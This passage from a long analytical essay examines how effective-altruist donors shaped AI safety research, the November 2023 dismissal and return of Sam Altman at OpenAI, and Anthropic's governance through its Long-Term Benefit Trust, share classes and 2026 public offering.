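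Bankman-Fried was also one of the largest political donors in the United States. His declared contributions for the 2022 elections came to about $40 million, mostly for Democrats, and he later said that he had given Republicans a similar amount through groups that do not name their donors. Protect Our Future, a campaign group he funded, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at FHI, campaigned on preventing pandemics and lost by a wide margin. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried had used stolen customer money for his political donations, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud.

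### How donors shape research without giving orders

Nobody has produced a letter in which Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy told a researcher what to conclude. But donors with strong views can influence research without giving such instructions, because they can fund people who already share those views, and everyone else can see who gets funded.

Funders can influence which questions researchers study. FHI's staff liked Open Philanthropy's money because it let them drop work like the Amlin project, and Sandberg explains that the foundation was "aligned with FHI's mission". He is right that this made the researchers freer, but it also meant that research on the questions the funder cared about grew fastest. Much the same may be happening now with interpretability, research into what goes on inside a neural network. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety,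 has called the surge of interest in one branch of it misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His explanation is hard to check, because other researchers find the subject promising.

Hiring makes the effect last. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg says this selected for people who truly loved the institute's kind of work. It would also have selected for people who thought the work important. An employer can reasonably want that, but it is a poor way to find out whether the enterprise is based on a mistake.

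Self-censorship is the most worrying of these effects, and the best-known complaint about it came from inside the two British centres. In December 2021 Cremer described on the EA Forum what happened when she and Kemp circulated *Democratising Risk*. More than twenty people reviewed the paper, and the published text was version 28. The pair lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. In private these scholars named Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair for writing things they agreed with but would not dare to write themselves.

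Cremer cautioned, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," but she thought the fear was damaging either way. She proposed breaking up the large funding bodies, giving ordinary members control over some of the money and paying for critical work.

The funders answered within days. MacAskill said it pained him to hear of the pressure and offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. Another grant-maker promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions, and a third wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said his organisation also wanted to pay for critiques.

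Some replies were less gracious. One reader thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted things instead of arguing for them, and that this explained most of the hostility. The reader also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", which was a fair question, but added that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of a wrong argument if believing it would do harm. Several others objected strongly. A young researcher who read that exchange could reasonably have believed the reassurances were sincere and still have kept quiet.

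Later events give the funders some support. Kemp stayed at CSER and in 2022 led a widely reported paper on catastrophic climate change. A year later, FLI listed that paper among the centre's achievements when it announced a $1 million grant, in Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). FLI had also funded a five-year post for the centre's next director, whom Cambridge could not otherwise have recruited. But this is weak evidence about self-censorship in general, because punishing Kemp after so much publicity would have been embarrassing. No one has counted the researchers who never published, who are the most likely to suffer.

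### Advice to governments and the United Nations

Both centres gave governments and international bodies a great deal of advice. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers who presented to the British Parliament. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. According to FLI's grant page, CSER advised the UN Secretary-General, the World Health Organization, and the British, American and EU authorities, among others, in 2022. Some junior FHI staff went to work in government for a time.

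Decisions that changed as a result are much harder to find. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021, and a British minister spoke well of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on national resilience that FHI helped to write. These are signs of attention, but politicians quote many books. Ough writes that FHI helped shape governments' biosecurity policies but does not say which ones. Ord advised on the Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN's members adopted in September 2024. A great many diplomats and campaigners also worked on it, so his contribution could be anything from considerable to nil.

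The clearest evidence of influence concerns research funding in the United States. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Open Philanthropy understood that the letter was part of the reason a National Science Foundation official contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who then argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over public research agencies than it had expected. It also suspected a link between the 2015 grants and a Pentagon programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence for it.

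Sometimes the university made it hard for researchers to use money that donors offered. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day and gave analysis to officials from several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of second waves. A donor offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept a grant that was partly for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

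### The money in 2026

The sums have become much larger since then. The table lists some of the larger ones, and the figures in the last two rows are Coefficient Giving's own.

| Year | Donor | Sum | For | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | about $7 million | 37 research teams | Kumar |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3 million | FHI | Oxford Martin School |
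| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | around $100 million | The long-term future, including AI | EA Forum |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | AI safety, security and training | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion (planned) | AI | Coefficient Giving |

No reliable total exists for the field. Together, Coefficient Giving's figure and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $29 million for AI come to at least $380 million for 2025. This leaves out smaller donors, governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, counted only a little over $205 million in published Coefficient Giving grants for work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Many commitments may not yet have appeared as grants, or the categories may differ.

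Government funding has grown from almost nothing. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI safety institute, and in 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic and Amazon among others. American federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer. Public money is also reaching the older centres. *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), a University of Cambridge advertisement for a job at CSER, describes a programme to connect researchers with civil servants, paid for by UKRI, the national research funder. These sums are far smaller than those from Coefficient Giving, which in 2025 alone committed more than twice the cost of the British taskforce.

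Most of the new money goes to people outside universities. Non-profits can hire faster, and researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to wait for journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers post their results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members need the trust of existing ones. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they were busy, didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

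Donors probably have more power over research done outside universities. Oxford's philosophers exasperated FHI, but they did not need Open Philanthropy's approval. A professor with a permanent post can annoy a foundation and still draw a salary, which staff at a non-profit that gets most of its budget from one foundation cannot count on. The reviewers on the forum may depend on the same foundation.

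Companies that pay for research on the ethics of AI have a cruder conflict of interest, since the research may be about their own products. In 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, and Amazon shared the cost of an American public programme on fairness in AI. Critics have compared such gifts with the tobacco industry's funding of science. Staff inside a company can face more direct pressure. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, so some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to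 be approved.

A foundation has no such power to block a paper. But a researcher who falls out with Coefficient Giving has few other sources of comparable funding, while one who falls out with Google can try Microsoft or a public agency. The donors are not always disinterested, either. Musk co-founded OpenAI five months after the 2015 grants were announced, and Tallinn became an early investor in Anthropic.

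## OpenAI: a grant, a board seat and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Several of OpenAI's founders feared the technology they set out to build. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he launched OpenAI with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. According to California Insider, Musk still says he helped found it because of the risk of runaway AGI.

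OpenAI's founders considered a government project, which they thought unworkable, and a start-up backed by venture capital. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they chose a non-profit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. In an early email to Musk, Altman suggested that five people, including Dustin Moskovitz, should decide how to use the technology for the world's benefit. Moskovitz never joined the board, but a grant funded with his money later secured a seat for someone else.

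### The grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in three yearly payments and received no shares. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

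According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the work it funded. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, among other things. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety work at a leading laboratory would gain respectability and offer better careers. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret, but by 2017 it no longer saw a clear disagreement.

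The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable partners largely because of its technical advisers' views, but it did not name those advisers. If they included Amodei or Christiano, OpenAI's own employees helped to persuade the grant-maker that OpenAI was a good choice. The disclosure lets readers discount the judgment, but it does not show whether an adviser with weaker ties to OpenAI would have agreed.

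The $30 million grant was a large sum for OpenAI in 2017. Musk, its main early backer, put in $38 million over its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), which was more than 400 times the grant.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but there is little public evidence that it did. One director's effect on a board is always hard to isolate, as defenders of the grant say, but this was also the case when Open Philanthropy decided to pay for the seat.

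### How the board could dismiss its chief executive

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, and the non-profit's board had a duty to put its mission before investors' profits, which were capped. Microsoft could earn at most 20 times its first $1 billion, according to a court filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in the journalist Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without investors' consent.

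Altman's critics lacked such a majority until three directors left in 2023, including Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival AI company. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The table shows the six remaining directors and the ties to effective altruism that Semafor reported.

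| Director | Main job | Reported ties to EA | Signed the dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank funded by Open Philanthropy | Formerly at Open Philanthropy and other EA-linked groups; on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Scientist at RAND | On the boards of Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes |
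| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Former colleague of Moskovitz at Facebook; on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | No organisational tie; views on AI generally sympathetic to EA | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None | No |

VentureBeat wrote that all the outside directors had EA connections, and Semafor called all three directors' ties deep. That is a fair description of Toner and McCauley, whom William MacAskill had named earlier that year as two of the movement's "senior figures". D'Angelo's ties are to a donor, through a former employer and a software company, although he had voiced similar worries about AI. In September 2023 OpenAI had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", which is hard to reconcile with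 McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures, a central EA charity.

### Five days in November

Altman and the outside directors had been falling out for about a year. Toner said in a podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2024), that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her testimony, excerpted in Heath, describes several other quarrels. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a Quora product that used several companies' language models, including OpenAI's. The directors also found out that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. He had not told them, and he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

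They could not agree on new directors either. The candidates included Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, and three other AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally preferred people with experience of commercial start-ups.

In October Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. Altman then told him that McCauley also wanted Toner to go, but McCauley denied saying so.

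Within weeks Sutskever was working with Toner against Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

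On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the dismissal the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and also removed Brockman from the board. Toner acknowledged in testimony that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or consulted Microsoft, according to Field and Lopatto's summary in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

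That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, but the talks quickly ended. Murati was texting Altman about how to bring him back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

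The staff could leave, and the directors had no way to replace them. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, since employees might not have lost the value of their shares. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, calculated that compensating them for the shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake. Many employees were surely also loyal to Altman, but with that much money involved it is hard to tell how much loyalty mattered.

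The directors also made a weak case to the staff. They gave no examples, and Murati would not tell her team how much she had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

### Was it an EA coup?

Commentators soon described the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists. Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's donors, partly accepted this, telling Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". The description means little unless the directors acted because of the movement's beliefs about AI or to further its interests.

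Four out of six is the smallest possible majority, so Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman without both D'Angelo and Sutskever, and any one of the four could have stopped it. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for longer than anyone else is known to have, and he and Murati supplied much of the evidence. Murati had written down her complaints in September 2022, mostly about constant panic and changing priorities. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to Field.

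The reasons that the directors later gave under oath are more mixed. In testimony quoted by Heath, McCauley confirmed six incidents that a lawyer put to her:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test version of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a joint safety review.
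- He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley's opinion of Toner.
- He wrongly said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

Four of the six involve safety, which gives the coup theory some support. But only the first is a disagreement about how much safety expertise OpenAI needed. The other three are complaints that Altman misled the directors or left them uninformed. A director with no opinion about human extinction could also find that intolerable. Someone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous would probably find it worse, so this worldview may have made Toner and McCauley less forgiving without being their reason for acting.

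Toner denied the most common version of the theory when she left the board. "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work," Toner (2023) wrote. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the old board's public statement was accurate. O'Brien and Hadero reported the firm's finding that Altman's conduct nevertheless "did not mandate removal".

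Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, commissioned the review, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. But the review said that the directors who dismissed Altman acted in good faith, so it was probably not written to flatter him. Its finding on safety is also compatible with McCauley's list, if the directors cared less about whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous than about whether Altman had told the truth about the model's review.

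The claim that Altman misled them is less certain than the memo suggested. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever admits that he accepted Murati's account of several episodes without speaking to the others involved. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. He called the dismissal process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The better evidence for a coup dates from after the dismissal. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A non-profit director can hold that view without being an effective altruist, since the mission was to benefit humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive. But few directors of an ordinary company would have said it, and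 it must have alarmed people whose jobs and shares depended on OpenAI.

Sutskever and Toner disagree about the Anthropic talks. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most in favour of a merger and that none of the others opposed it. He did not know which side had approached the other first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote after the transcript came out that she had not arranged the call and that the other directors did not support the merger. She did testify that making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

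OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky and, through his marriage, to the Amodeis. These links are real and may explain why the board thought of Anthropic, although any board that had just dismissed its chief executive might have called a rival run by former colleagues. They are poor evidence of motive, because if the four directors had dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have approached Anthropic first. Instead they appointed Murati, who began working to bring Altman back, and the merger talks started only the next day.

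The evidence fits a dispute over honesty and control much better than a plan by the effective altruism movement. The movement still mattered, because it helps explain why two of the decisive votes belonged to people Altman could not easily win over with money or shares.

### Who has controlled OpenAI since

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* that Microsoft got a non-voting seat. Microsoft gave up the seat the following year. In March 2024 Altman returned to the board, which also added three directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. None of the four safety researchers from the previous year's discussions got a seat.

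Two months later Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had failed, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that the new board agreed that AI needed effective regulation. The board had just formed a safety and security committee led by its own directors. Altman was one of its first members and so helped oversee his own decisions until he left the committee that September.

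In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It can still appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so it formally retains the power that the old board used in 2023. But according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Taylor chairs both boards. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board.

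The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can block the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the one Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers part of their agreements with OpenAI, so public officials can enforce them. Open Philanthropy had one vote on the board for about four years but no power comparable to the committee's, so it relied on Karnofsky to persuade the other directors.

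Musk's lawsuit asked the court to return OpenAI to non-profit status and remove Altman and Brockman, according to DW. In May 2026 an advisory jury found for OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not have to consider the fear of extinction, which Musk gives as his reason for founding OpenAI. Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* quotes the words "Issues of extinction are excluded" from the argument over evidence.

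At the trial, Musk's lawyer played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman acknowledged that the old board had the legal power to dismiss him but said that this had not worked in practice. A Foundation board that tried again to dismiss him would have a clearer legal position on safety, and perhaps better advice. It would also face employees with even more to lose. KTVU reported that the company was worth $852 billion, roughly ten times the valuation under discussion in November 2023.

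## Anthropic: founders, trustees and new wealth

Several of Anthropic's founders had been close to effective altruism for years before the company existed, whereas Open Philanthropy had to pay for its seat on OpenAI's board. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering on record. The company's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and some of the money will probably go to groups that judge whether Anthropic's models are safe.

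### Founders, investors and staff

Dario Amodei's sister says he followed GiveWell from about the time it opened. He later advised Open Philanthropy. He, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Ben Mann, another co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

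Three of the movement's largest donors, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. FTX's investment in 2021 gave it about 8 per cent of the company. The FTX estate sold this stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile on the investment site Augment. Tallinn and Moskovitz now matter less to the company than they did, since it had raised $141 billion before its public offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But they also fund much of the research into the dangers of AI, and their investments gave them a financial interest in a company that their grantees assess.

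Holden Karnofsky moved from funding AI safety to working on it at Anthropic. He led the work on the latest version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. The new version, announced in February 2026, recommends that large AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims.

This is more influence over a company's rules than Karnofsky is known to have had at OpenAI. Critics think Anthropic influences him instead. In a post on LessWrong, he argued for getting companies to do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which critics see as the kind of conclusion to expect from people with Anthropic shares. In his defence, he held this opinion before he took the job. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that it should work with a leading laboratory, when it took no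 shares in return. His family's stake in Anthropic has since become enormous.

Joe Carlsmith made a similar move, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at the grant-maker, where he came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. An early summary of the hypotheses the team was testing was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". At Anthropic he took a job helping to design Claude's character and the written principles for its behaviour.

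Less senior staff also have ties to the movement. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory together had fewer than half as many registrants.

### What they say about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders do not accept the effective altruist label, as several statements collected by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop* show. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Askell has called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

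These statements are compatible with the record, since a person can give away a tenth of their income, admire GiveWell and dislike the name. Askell was speaking about the company, not herself, and the conference numbers are consistent with what she said, because 30 people are a very small part of a workforce in the thousands. But someone who had read only these statements would be surprised to learn who signed the pledge and who provided the early money. The leaders have good reasons to keep their distance, including a hostile memo about the Amodeis that circulated in the White House in September 2026.

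Critics sometimes describe Anthropic's ties to effective altruism in a way that leaves no room for a truthful denial. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes many of the company's newly rich employees as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or people who are at least curious about the movement. It is hard to see what an employee could say to be excluded from all three groups.

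Asking which of Anthropic's decisions would have been different without effective altruism is more useful than asking whether it is an effective altruist company. Two possible examples are Karnofsky's work on the safety policy and the unusual way the company chooses its board.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like the company that OpenAI formed in 2025. Its directors may pursue both profits for investors and its stated mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But investors usually choose a company's directors and may choose people who care mainly about profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's response, a special class of shares that lets outsiders choose a growing number of the directors.

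These Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees. The shares carry no right to profits, and the trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic created the shares in 2023, when it closed a funding round, and set the trustees' power to grow over time and as the company raised more money. By 2026 the trustees could elect four of the seven directors.

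In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director by 7 October 2026. Holders of common shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trustees had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Their fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

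While the seat was empty, the trustees had chosen three of the six directors. Those three could at best tie a vote, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months they had no majority against him, and the trustees could have given them one by filling the seat.

The trustees themselves have changed a great deal. The original five all had links to effective altruism:

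- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity whose programmes GiveWell had recommended.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy.
- Jason Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Zachary Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures and now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Only Shah is still a trustee. He serves with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in the summer of 2026; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October, when one place remained empty.

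Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, so they may depend on the company's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. But they are probably less likely than the first group to have friends among the founders. The change also makes it harder to describe the trust as a means for effective altruists to control Anthropic, a description that fit its 2023 membership fairly well.

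Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. In August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. (Matt Clifford, who had advised the British government on AI, has also joined Anthropic.) A trustee who may want a job at the company later has some reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a ban on owning shares while in office does not change that, though nobody has suggested that Cuéllar was a lenient trustee.

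It is much less clear how shareholders could change or abolish the trust. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, but a separate trust agreement governs the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the necessary share would rise as the trustees gained power. It did not say how large the supermajority had to be. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Another unpublished document, the voting agreement, might also limit whom the trustees can appoint to the board.

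### Control after the public offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document that American companies file before they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) explains the company's five classes of stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and four of them are in the table.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
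|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

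The trustees choose most of the directors, and the founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, can choose the rest. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's.

Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not one of the seven. Mann, the founder who had publicly identified as an effective altruist, therefore has no part in the controlling vote. Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder, and there is no evidence that his beliefs had anything to do with his exclusion.

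The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees should eventually have more power than the founders. After the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article. A hostile buyer would then be unable to replace the whole board in one year.

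Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, however, that while the founders remain, they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This power would be decisive in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees tried to remove Dario Amodei through their directors, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and the staff and founders might also be able to vote to take away the trustees' power.

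Because the trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, a consequence the trust's designers may not have wanted. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

Anthropic's public benefit mission adds little certainty. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly, in the agency's report, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

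### Has the trust ever overruled management?

There is no public record of the trustees or their directors overruling Dario Amodei. This may be partly because the trustees do not run the company. They advise its leaders, and they elect and remove directors. According to Bilanz, they can also block important decisions. In loops's account, this power is more limited. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trustees could then presumably ask their directors to vote against the action. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them before the action went ahead.

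Management and the trustees have had no open conflict, but it is hard to tell why. They may have agreed, perhaps because management avoided proposals that the trustees would have disliked, or the trustees may have objected and given way. The only evidence is the seat the trustees left empty for months, which suggests that they were not expecting a fight. Board minutes or an account from a former trustee would be much better evidence. OpenAI's quarrels became public largely because its directors dismissed the chief executive and later had to testify, and nothing similar has happened at Anthropic.

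### The pledges

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei gave as his reason "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". This argument about inequality does not depend on longtermism, and a left-wing critic of effective altruism could accept it.

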